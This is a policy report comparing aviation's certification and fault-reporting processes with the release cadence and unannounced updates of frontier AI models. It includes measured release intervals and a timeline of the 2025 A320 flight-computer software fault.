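# Release Cadence and Regulatory Review Cycles for Frontier AI

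## What is being monitored, and by whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of other companies build these models and keep changing them after public release, which makes them hard to monitor. If a user reports that a model did something dangerous, the company may have replaced that model by the time investigators find the cause. Their finding then describes a model few people still use, and someone has to test whether the replacement has the same fault.

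Aviation regulators do a comparable job under easier conditions. An airliner type flies for decades, so an explanation that arrives a year late still applies to aircraft in service. Aviation is a useful comparison for AI but a slightly unfair one, because much of the regulators' method depends on the design staying the same.

### How aviation approves a design and watches it in service

Aviation safety law mainly regulates the aircraft type, a design that many individual aircraft share. Before a new type may enter service, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues these certificates in Europe, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them in the United States.

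The European process has four stages, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*. The manufacturer presents a fairly mature design, and EASA settles the certification basis, the set of rules the design has to meet. The two then agree on how the manufacturer will demonstrate compliance with each rule. The demonstration usually takes longest. It includes simulations, flight tests and ground tests of how the structure withstands bird strikes and fatigue, as EASA's *Aircraft certification* explains, and EASA's experts review documents and witness tests according to the risk. If the evidence satisfies them, EASA issues the certificate. The whole process takes years for a large airliner. EASA separately approves the manufacturer's design organisation, checking that it has the necessary procedures, skills and resources.

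Regulators can add rules when an aircraft design has a feature that existing rules don't cover. When Airbus proposed a new kind of fuel tank inside the fuselage of its A321XLR, EASA wrote special conditions on crash safety, fire safety and occupant protection. Regulators add these rules before the aircraft enters service, and for a feature that everyone can identify.

Later changes to the design need approval too. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US federal regulations (eCFR), classes a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. For a major change, the applicant must supply data, show that the change and the areas it affects still comply, and certify in a statement that they do. An approved design therefore changes only at known points, and each major change has a file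 explaining why the new version is acceptable.

Continuing airworthiness, the work of keeping an aircraft type safe for as long as it flies, begins once the type enters service. eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* makes each US airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its own aircraft, even when it pays another firm to maintain them.

Much of the information comes from occurrence reports. An occurrence is any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody dealt with it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), pilots, designers, mechanics, air traffic staff and ground handlers must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk within days of learning of them. Other occurrences can be reported voluntarily. The purpose is prevention, and employers may not penalise staff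 over what they report unless the conduct was wilful or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk. The list of reportable events also grows as technology changes. Papageorgiou (2026), in *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*, describes how the list was expanded in August 2026 to include abnormal behaviour of a system after an information security incident, such as a malware infection.

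According to EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, an airline normally takes a technical problem to the manufacturer, which investigates. If the same problem could appear on other aircraft, the manufacturer notifies the regulator and suggests a remedy. EASA reviews the data, may ask for changes, and then issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect the aircraft, change it or stop flying it. Operators get less time to comply when the danger is greater. EASA publishes a draft for comment unless the matter is urgent, and on rare occasions, when no remedy is available in time, it grounds the aircraft type. EASA's *Airworthiness Directives* states that nobody in Europe may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive allows, unless the authorities grant an exemption.

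Accident investigators work outside this chain. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where the accident happened is responsible for the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative, according to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention?* from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation authority, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines probable causes and recommends changes. The FAA does not have to adopt a recommendation, but it must respond formally and give its reasons. Because investigators cannot order fixes and have no approval of their own to defend,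 they are well placed to criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

During training, software adjusts a frontier model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Company staff, sometimes with outside assessors, then test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Release is when the company first offers a named model or version to users outside the company.

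In a staged release, a company first gives access to a small group, then widens it step by step. It can also limit a version to selected customers indefinitely. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 list Claude Fable 5.2 alongside Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities but is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified.

Model retirement is often partial. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from the chat section of ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, but customers of its Daybreak Blue programme will keep it, according to the notice copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A model that most users have lost may still be in use elsewhere, which matters to anyone considering closing a safety investigation because the model has been retired.

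A company can change much about a model between release and retirement without changing its name. An unannounced update is any change to a model, its instructions or its safeguards that leaves the name the same. This includes changes described in the company's release notes, because a user who sees only the name can't tell that anything changed.

The weights are the deepest layer, and a company can train a model further and release the new weights under the old label. It is hard to tell from outside when this has happened. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read and less reliant on bullet points. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes the change in style but not how it was made. Some labels are designed to point to newer versions as they are released. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026)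 reports that developers could access a February 2026 update of an earlier model through the label "gpt-5.2-chat-latest".

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation with its model. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt in its Claude apps, but those updates do not reach the API, the programming interface through which other firms' software uses the model. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and in a customer's product on the same day. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which applies only to some chats with web search turned off.

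Safeguards include separate filters that screen requests and replies. Tightening or loosening a filter changes what users can get from a model even when its weights stay the same. Tools matter at least as much, because a model that can open files or run code can do harm that a model limited to text cannot. OpenAI's May update also removed canvas, a side panel for editing text and code. In September 2026, OpenAI added a plugin for analysing connected business data, and the entry for it in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* includes no new model name.

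The last variable is computing effort. Many models can reason at length before they answer, and the company can set how much they reason or let software decide case by case. More effort can make a model more capable at both useful and harmful tasks, even though its name stays the same.

The standard for judging a model's behavior also changes. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and in August 2026 the company revised the guidance on false premises and on relationships with teenagers, according to a later edition of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. By contrast, EASA normally leaves an aircraft manufacturer's certification basis unchanged for five years.

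### Eight monitoring tasks

This section distinguishes eight monitoring jobs, which different people do at very different speeds. The examples below follow two imaginary faults, a worn engine seal and a model that has begun to recommend overdoses of a common medicine.

| Task | Aviation example | Frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect:** notice that something may be wrong | An airline's engine monitoring picks up early deterioration | An automated filter flags several conversations with dangerous doses |
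| **Contain:** stop the harm before anyone knows the cause | The airline takes the aircraft out of service | The company restores the previous version of the model |
| **Notify:** tell the people who may need to act | The airline reports the occurrence to the manufacturer and the authority | The company alerts a regulator and the firms that use the model in health apps |
| **Sort:** rank the report by risk and link it to similar ones | Analysts give the report a risk classification, which the authority reviews | Staff separate errors that any user could meet from those a user provoked on purpose |
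| **Explain:** find the cause | Engineers trace the deterioration to the seal | Researchers rerun the conversations and trace the errors to a late round of training |
| **Decide:** choose what must happen | The authority issues an airworthiness directive | The company or a regulator rules that the new version may not return without a fix |
| **Correct:** remove the fault | Airlines fit a redesigned seal | The company retrains the model |
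| **Check the correction:** confirm that it worked | The airline tests the repaired engine on the ground and in flight | Testers repeat the failing requests, reword them and watch live use |

Containing an engine fault is expensive because a grounded aircraft earns nothing, so the airline and the manufacturer both want an explanation quickly. An AI company that can restore last week's model in an afternoon is under less pressure to find one. It may contain the harm without ever learning the cause, and the next round of training could then bring the fault back.

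The two columns also differ in who does the work. Aviation spreads the tasks over several organisations, and EASA can receive independent reports of the same problem from an airline, a maintenance firm and a production company. US maintenance rules also separate tasks within organisations by barring mechanics from carrying out required inspections of their own work. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer is in effect both the manufacturer and the airline. It holds most of the evidence and can carry out nearly all eight tasks alone. Businesses that build the model into their products are a little like airlines, but they cannot inspect its internals.

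### Differences that bear on speed

A stable design matters most. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and judges that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. Because the design is shared, an explanation of a fault in one aircraft can help the whole fleet even if it takes a long time to find. With AI, the explanation has to carry over to a successor whose weights, instructions and tools may all be different.

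An FAA directive still applies to an aircraft whose owner has modified the part in question. If the modification interferes with the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve an alternative, and either show that the modification removed the danger or propose specific action to address it. A similar rule for AI would require a company to show that a new model lacks its predecessor's known fault. That seems reasonable, though it would add work to every replacement.

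Aircraft faults are also easier to recognise. Most are either physical or departures from what engineers specified in advance. An engine has approved limits for rotor speed and exhaust temperature, so engineers know which numbers to monitor. A frontier model has no comparable list, because people use it for almost anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what these systems can do depends on context, prompting, connected tools and the other software they interact with. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Detection therefore partly involves working out what a fault would look like, and sorting faults requires judgements that reading an exhaust gauge does not.

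Investigators of AI incidents could have better evidence than air accident investigators, who have to protect the wreckage and reconstruct what happened. A company can store an exact copy of a model and run it again years later, so replacing a model need not destroy the evidence. But the copy is only useful with the system prompt, filter settings, tools and effort level in force at the time, plus a record of the conversation. Without those, investigators may be testing a system that no one ever used.

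How a company distributes a model determines how much control it keeps over it. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send it requests. The developer can change every copy it hosts within hours, while no aircraft manufacturer can change a fleet spread across the world's airports that quickly. The developer can also introduce a new fault into every hosted copy just as fast.

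A downloadable model is one whose weights the developer has published for others to run on their own machines. The developer can replace the original file with a corrected version, but it cannot recall existing copies, and the people who have them can remove safeguards through further training. Every airliner is on a national register, and the country that keeps the register is responsible for getting directives to the owner. Nobody keeps such a register for downloaded weights, so containment and correction depend on users whom the developer may be unable to find.

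## Measuring how often frontier models change

OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to outside users on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). These two flagship releases were 75 days apart. But OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between those dates, so its release days were about 19 days apart on average. In October it also updated Sol and Luna without renaming them.

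All of these counts are correct, but they suit different users. A laboratory that runs in-depth tests on the most capable model can plan around flagship releases. A clinic whose software runs on GPT-6 Luna needs to know about the October updates and may not care about Astra.

### A worked example from dated releases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a dated list of models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The version used here runs to August 13, 2026. Measuring the interval between releases requires a rule for which models to count, and the table applies two rules to each company. The narrow rule counts the first OpenAI model under each new version number, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, and only Anthropic's larger models, Opus and Fable. The broad rule counts all the days on which each company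 released a listed model.

| Company and rule | Period | Days between releases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, narrow | Aug 7, 2025 to Jul 9, 2026 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77 | 52.5 |
| OpenAI, broad | same | 61, 37, 28, 56, 28, 12, 37, 12, 65 | 37 |
| Anthropic, narrow | Nov 24, 2025 to Jul 24, 2026 | 73, 70, 42, 12, 45 | 45 |
| Anthropic, broad | same | 73, 12, 58, 42, 12, 21, 24 | 24 |

Most of the difference between OpenAI's 52.5 days and Anthropic's 24 comes from mixing the two rules, so it doesn't show that Anthropic releases models twice as often. Under the narrow rule, the companies' figures are about a week apart. The starting date matters too. If Anthropic's broad series also begins in August 2025, it includes three earlier releases and its median rises to 32 days, close to OpenAI's 37.

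With so few intervals, a single model can change the median substantially. Leaving Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of Anthropic's broad series merges gaps of 12 and 58 days into one of 70, which raises the median from 24 to 33 days. These data are therefore too imprecise to support a monitoring plan that depends on the difference between three and five weeks.

The list also omits models without enough benchmark results to get an ECI score. GPT-5-Codex, a coding model from September 2025, has no score but appears in another Epoch AI dataset. Adding it lowers OpenAI's broad median from 37 to 32.5. Neither Anthropic series includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

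Even the release date can depend on which event one chooses. Epoch's data give OpenAI's o3 a publication date of December 20, 2024 and a version release date of April 16, 2025, 117 days later. Staged releases make the date less clear still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout to a limited set of organisations first and to paying users "over the coming days", and the company also staggered GPT-5.6. A release counts from the first outside access, but a regulator worried about mass use might reasonably count from the last stage.

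Extending OpenAI's narrow series to December 2026 raises a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6. The next release with a new version number was GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents as nearly matching Astra at a fifth of the price. It came out on September 29, while OpenAI held back the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra for misbehaving, according to Schenck's (2026) *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*. If GPT-6.1 Sol counts, the last two intervals are 26 and 49 days and the median for the whole series is 49. If only flagships count, a single 75-day interval replaces those two and the median is 56.

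The exact dates of Anthropic's later releases are harder to determine. OpenAI's comparison tables for GPT-6 Astra include Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 was released within 41 days of Opus 5. Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, dates Claude Fable 5.2 to November 2026. These dates are too imprecise to include in the median, so Anthropic's median of 24 days covers only the period up to July.

### Changes that release counts miss

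A model's score can change more in an update that keeps its name than between separately named models. Epoch scored the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 and the October version at 134.3, a difference of 4.3 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are 3.3 points apart. A count of new names would record two releases for the smaller change (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and none for the larger one. Updates don't always raise the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 144.6 in March 2025 to 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June, although differences that small are within the margin of error.

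Flagship counts also leave out some of the most widely used models. On May 5, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model for all users, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), which describes that model as the "daily driver" for hundreds of millions of people. Epoch scores GPT-5.5 Instant about 15 points below GPT-5.5, so nobody tracking the capability frontier would have reason to record it. According to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*, developers reach it through the label "chat-latest", which has no version number.

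Older models can keep changing after their successors arrive. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's safety documents, lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, although GPT-6.1 Sol had been available since September 29. A separate entry covers an October 29 update to Luna, three days after OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

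Continual changes to a model make its test results hard to compare over time. In the system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI warns that it is "continually iterating" on its models. The card's scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Readers can't tell how much of a difference comes from changes in the model and how much is noise. A footnote to the GPT-6 Astra announcement adds that GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version in the API.

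Those are the changes OpenAI chose to document. To catch others, an outsider can send a hosted model the same requests at regular intervals and compare the replies. This takes many requests because replies vary from one run to the next. Suppose an update lowers a model's refusal rate on a set of dangerous requests from 95% to 90%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a monitor would need about 430 requests before the update and 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop from 95% to 94%, the monitor would need more than 8,000 requests before the update and as many after it. The method also can't detect changes in behaviour that the requests don't test.

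The best example of a version change that mattered comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI had already reported its tests of Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). It tested this checkpoint on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish exact success rates, but a first completion is a real change in what the model can do. An evaluator who retested only when a company announced a new model would have kept the older, lower estimate.

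AISI could see the change because Anthropic gave it access. Outsiders usually learn of a version that stays inside a company only when the company discloses it, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, so they cannot calculate the interval between such versions.

Pre-release versions fall somewhere in between, because outsiders sometimes test them. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and ended some tasks too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. If so, they reviewed a version that customers never received. Epoch's data include pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and give each the same score as the released version.

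### What a shared tester faces

A regulator or testing institute that covers the whole industry has to keep up with every company at once. Release rates add. If one company releases a model every *a* days on average and another every *b* days, the average gap *D* between releases from either of them is given by

1/*D* = 1/*a* + 1/*b*

OpenAI's broad series averages 37 days and Anthropic's 35, so a tester covering both would see a release about every 18 days. (The formula needs averages. Medians don't combine this way.)

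Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven companies and found an average gap of 8 days between releases in the first half of 2026. That works out to an average of one release per company every 56 days, very close to OpenAI's narrow series. This is one writer's count and should be treated as approximate. For instance, Segreto puts GPT-3 and GPT-4 29 months apart, but by Epoch's dates the gap is more than 33 months.

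Averages also obscure clusters of releases. Epoch's list for July 2026 has twelve models from eight companies, released on seven days. Five of them, from three companies, came out on July 8 and 9. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, marked six new entries on its index in eight days that month. A tester staffed for the average week would have had a backlog by July 10, and probably still would have had one when Kimi K3 came out on July 16.

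### How long a model stays the most capable

For some purposes, the relevant interval is how long a model remains the most capable. An evaluator who has thoroughly studied the most capable model, for example, may only want to know how long it will be before another model surpasses it.

Epoch AI measured how often the leading model changes by recording each model that beat all earlier ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index and counting the days until another model beat it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The median lead across the 17 leaders from February 2024 to June 2026 was about seven weeks. Epoch publicised the result in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026.

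The finding still holds in Epoch's later data. The 16 completed leads from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro lasted a median of 48 days. The next leader, Claude Fable 5, was still ahead in mid-August, 65 days after its release.

Which model leads is much less certain. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a new leader, even when the increase is well within the margin of error, and it re-estimates old scores as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the data behind the original finding, but Fable 5 led by 0.8 in the September data, though neither model had changed. Epoch notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

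Other indexes can give different results. In OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 4.5 points on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis put the two level on version 4.3, which has a different mix of tests. A rule that applied only to "the most capable model" would have to specify the index, the version and the size of lead that counts. Tunguz, an investor who used Artificial Analysis data, counted only jumps of at least three points and found a median gap of about three and a half months, roughly double Epoch's figure.

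### Whether the pace is accelerating

Segreto's figures are the strongest evidence that releases are accelerating. The average gap between releases across the seven companies was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Part of the decline comes from new entrants. Several of the seven had barely started releasing models in 2023, and each company that joins shortens the gap even if none of them speeds up.

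Comparing the same companies each year removes this effect. The next table uses Epoch's list to count the days in each year ending August 13 on which three companies released at least one newly named model.

| Company | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Google | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The combined count for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 12 to 19 to 27, so new entrants don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and then levelled off, while nearly all of Anthropic's increase came in the last year. Google's count rises steadily only if new versions of existing models are left out. With those included, its counts are 5, 11 and 9, and the last year looks like a slowdown.

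*Plotting AI model release cadence*, a June 2026 post, tested a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their releases. It reports acceleration at two of five companies. It counts 13 major releases for Anthropic and 11 for OpenAI since early 2023. Epoch's list, which includes smaller models and revisions, has 19 release days for Anthropic and 26 for OpenAI over the same period, so which company ranks first depends on what counts as a major release.

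OpenAI's flagship releases have, if anything, become less frequent. The first four intervals after GPT-5 have a median of 42 days, and the last four, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, have a median of 65.5 days. At least one of the later intervals includes a deliberate delay for safety testing. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said in September that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace. However, with the Sol, Luna and Terra models in autumn, named releases arrived about twice as often as in the year before, though this rate covers only eleven weeks.

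Tunguz found no upward trend in major companies' monthly releases since November 2025. Segreto compares whole years, so its numbers are consistent with this finding if the pace jumped around the end of 2025 and then held steady.

The leading model isn't being replaced any faster either. The first eight of the 16 completed leads have a median of 47.5 days, and the last eight have a median of 48. The average fell from 58 days to 46 because the three leads of 84 days or more are all in the earlier group. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the disappearance of long leads as a sign of fiercer competition, which seems fair, but it doesn't show that the typical leader is being replaced sooner.

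The evidence for acceleration is better for capability than for release frequency. Epoch finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. At the February rate, tasks get about 29% longer over OpenAI's median interval of 52.5 days, and nearly six times longer over a year.

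## Measuring how long aviation takes to find, explain and correct a fault

OpenAI's flagship releases have come about seven and a half weeks apart, while an airline in Europe has roughly three months to finish analysing one reported fault. That analysis is among the quicker stages of aviation's process, and the stages differ so much in length that no single figure describes the whole. In November 2025, airlines took about three days to deal with a software fault in nearly all of the 6,000 or so Airbus aircraft that might have had it, but the permanent rule followed more than seven months later.

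### Deadlines in European law

Under EU Regulation 376/2014, staff have 72 hours to report a significant occurrence after they become aware of it, barring exceptional circumstances. They normally report through their employer's system. The employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority, or to EASA if EASA approved the organisation. If both use all their time, the authority learns of the occurrence six days after the first person noticed it. Voluntary reports have no fixed deadline.

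Article 13 of the regulation sets the deadlines for analysis, which run from the day the original reporter gave notice. If the organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results and any action it plans to take within 30 days. The final results are due as soon as they are available and "in principle" within three months, so a hard case can take longer. Small organisations may outsource this analysis but remain responsible for it.

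These deadlines all concern passing on information. The organisation only has to act "in a timely manner" to correct the fault, and the authority has no deadline for deciding whether that action is good enough. In terms of the eight monitoring tasks, European law sets deadlines for notifying and explaining, but not for deciding or correcting.

The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when the reporting period starts. According to EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, a designer's or manufacturer's 72 hours begin when it identifies the unsafe condition. When automated equipment collects the data, they begin when the person responsible for analysing it detects the event. Evidence of a fault can therefore go unread in a flight recording for weeks without anyone missing a deadline. A similar rule for AI would have to specify whether the period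 starts when a filter flags a conversation or when an employee reads it, since under the second option a company could postpone its deadline by delaying the review.

Authorities in other countries may learn of a report even later, because each national authority has 30 days after entering it in its own database to copy it to the European Central Repository, which they all share. They must forward information as soon as possible if it may require action elsewhere.

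### Investigations, directives and new designs

Independent accident investigators take much longer than three months. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet flying for American Airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) met to finalise its investigation on January 27, 2026, almost a year later (Homendy, 2026). The NTSB took about two years to investigate the 2024 crash of a business jet on a Florida freeway, and found corrosion in both engines, according to the aviation magazine FLYING.

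Gathering the facts can take half of that time. UPS flight 2976 crashed on November 4, 2025, and the NTSB held its public hearing on the facts in May 2026. In its closing remarks, the NTSB (2026) said its staff were moving into "analysis mode", with the probable cause and recommendations still to come. Three cases are too few to establish a usual length, but it seems fair to expect a finished explanation of a serious accident to take one to two years.

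Public consultation adds weeks to an ordinary airworthiness directive. EASA (2026) took comments on one directive for the A320 family from January 8 to February 5, and on another from February 4 to March 4. Both consultations lasted 28 days and concerned revised Airbus maintenance documents that were already about two months old when the consultation opened. A directive normally takes effect 14 days after issue, according to EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026). Consultation and notice therefore take six weeks, not counting the time spent drafting the text and answering comments.

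Some directives take far longer. EASA consulted on one proposal for most of April 2026, then published a revised version on the day the first round closed. Another directive is based on Airbus bulletins from February 2025, which Airbus revised in March 2026, so EASA issued it at least 13 months after Airbus first published instructions. Airlines could follow those instructions in the meantime, but the directive made them mandatory.

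The certification basis for a new airliner is valid for five years, which is a rough guide to how long EASA expects the project to last.

### The A320 software fault

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without pilot input. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, an early notice from the French accident investigation bureau, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes NTSB records.

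Suspicion quickly fell on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces on the tail and wings. BEA's notice already suggested that the nose had dropped as control switched from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reports that the aircraft was flying again with a replacement computer by November 5.

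That contained the fault in one aircraft, but others with the same software kept flying because nobody had yet shown that the problem went beyond a single bad unit. Investigators sent the computers to Thales, a French electronics company, and attended the examination. Meanwhile, Airbus assessed the design of the flight control system and found a possible problem in the ELAC software.

Twenty-nine days after the event, on November 28, Airbus told operators to replace or modify the affected computers, and EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. According to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, Airbus's preliminary explanation was that "intense solar radiation" may have made the computer malfunction. In a later notice, EASA said a software update had introduced the weakness.

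The fix was mostly to undo the update. Airlines had to replace version L104 of the software with the earlier L103+ before an aircraft's next flight, although they could fly it without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work. ch-aviation (2025), an airline data company, reported that restoring the software took a few hours at most, and that some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA estimated three hours of work per aircraft, at a labour cost of $255 (*Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026). Its order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 needed the change.

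Airlines did most of the work overnight on November 28 and 29. By December 1, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed it.

| Date | Days after event | What happened | What investigators and regulators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 30, 2025 | 0 | The nose drops and the crew diverts | The event probably coincided with a switch between flight-control computers |
| Nov 5 | 6 | The aircraft is back in service | One computer had malfunctioned |
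| Nov 28 | 29 | Airbus, EASA and the FAA order the change | The latest software was suspect, with solar radiation a possible trigger |
| Dec 1 | 32 | Fewer than 100 aircraft still need the change | The same |
| Jan 29, 2026 | 91 | The NTSB publishes a preliminary report | Software design was a possible contributing factor |
| Apr 16 | 168 | EASA proposes a replacement directive | Which part numbers the problem affected, and which other computers were acceptable |
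| Jul 8 | 251 | EASA issues AD 2026-0134 | The malfunction was still only a "possible contributing factor" |

The January date comes from AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, and the last row from EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026).

The three-day response to the order was impressive, but passengers had been flying on aircraft with the faulty software for the 29 days before it. Working out that the fault was a fleet problem took almost all of the time needed to contain it. An AI developer that can restore an old model in minutes would face the same delay if it took a month to connect a harmful reply to a particular update.

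By November 28 regulators had good reason to suspect one software version, and an earlier version was available, so they acted before they knew exactly how the computer had failed. An AI company is in a similar position if it has kept the previous model and that model has no worse fault of its own.

The FAA could act on the same day as EASA partly because it already had a process for relying on a foreign authority's directive. Its order mostly adopts EASA's by reference. The FAA also skipped prior public comment, which US law allows for "good cause", and instead accepted comments until February 19, 2026, 83 days after the order.

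Acting early had drawbacks. Airbus revised its instructions twice within two days, to clarify which configurations were affected, according to the directive of July 2026. American Airlines first counted 340 affected aircraft and then 209. Avianca stopped selling tickets until December 8, and JetBlue still had 50 of its 150 affected aircraft to modify on Sunday afternoon. But the other US airlines reported little disruption, and these drawbacks look small compared with the danger. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevators could overstress the aircraft's structure.

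The permanent directive took much longer. EASA published its proposal 139 days after the emergency order, took comments for 14 days, and issued AD 2026-0134 69 days later. The new directive keeps the original requirements, but it defines the affected computers more precisely, accepts safe replacements other than L103+, and clarifies the changes that airlines must make to flight manuals. Because the emergency directive stayed in force throughout, the slow rulemaking did not keep the faulty software in service. About 32 days is therefore a better measure of how long aviation leaves people in danger than the 251 days it took to finish the paperwork.

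The explanation isn't finished either. EASA is confident that the update introduced the weakness, but its directive still cites only Airbus's preliminary assessment of what happened on flight 1230. Identifying the unsafe version was much quicker than working out exactly what went wrong, and airlines only needed to know which version was unsafe before they could act.

This case was also favourable because the symptom was obvious, the aircraft carried flight recorders, and going back one version removed the weakness. Other software faults can take much longer to judge. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA decided that a Boeing 737 Max navigation bug, first seen in service in November 2024, was not a safety risk.

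### How well the reporting system performs

Meeting a deadline is of little use if nobody has time to read the results. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), which covers 2015 to 2019, describes a system that became much better at collecting reports but apparently no better at analysing them.

The European Central Repository received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, or about 800 a day. The Commission estimates that the regulation made reports roughly 10% more complete. But the evaluation found no improvement in analysis and follow-up, which it attributes more to a shortage of resources than to any defect in the rules.

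National authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left them little time to analyse them. They did most of their data-quality checks by hand. Their yearly costs under the regulation rose from about €2 million in 2014 to almost €8 million in 2019, and the extra work required about three full-time employees per country. Because of the heavy workload and uncertainty about what counts as "analysis", the authorities took only a limited number of corrective and preventive actions.

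At an industry workshop, 23 of 25 company representatives said it was unclear what happened to their reports after the authorities received them. Fewer than half of the participants had taken corrective or preventive action because of an analysis, though almost all had used analyses for something, such as staff training. The Commission concluded that the lack of feedback from authorities somewhat reduced people's motivation to report. Sometimes an authority uploaded a report to the shared database without telling the authority it concerned, so the information didn't reach the right country.

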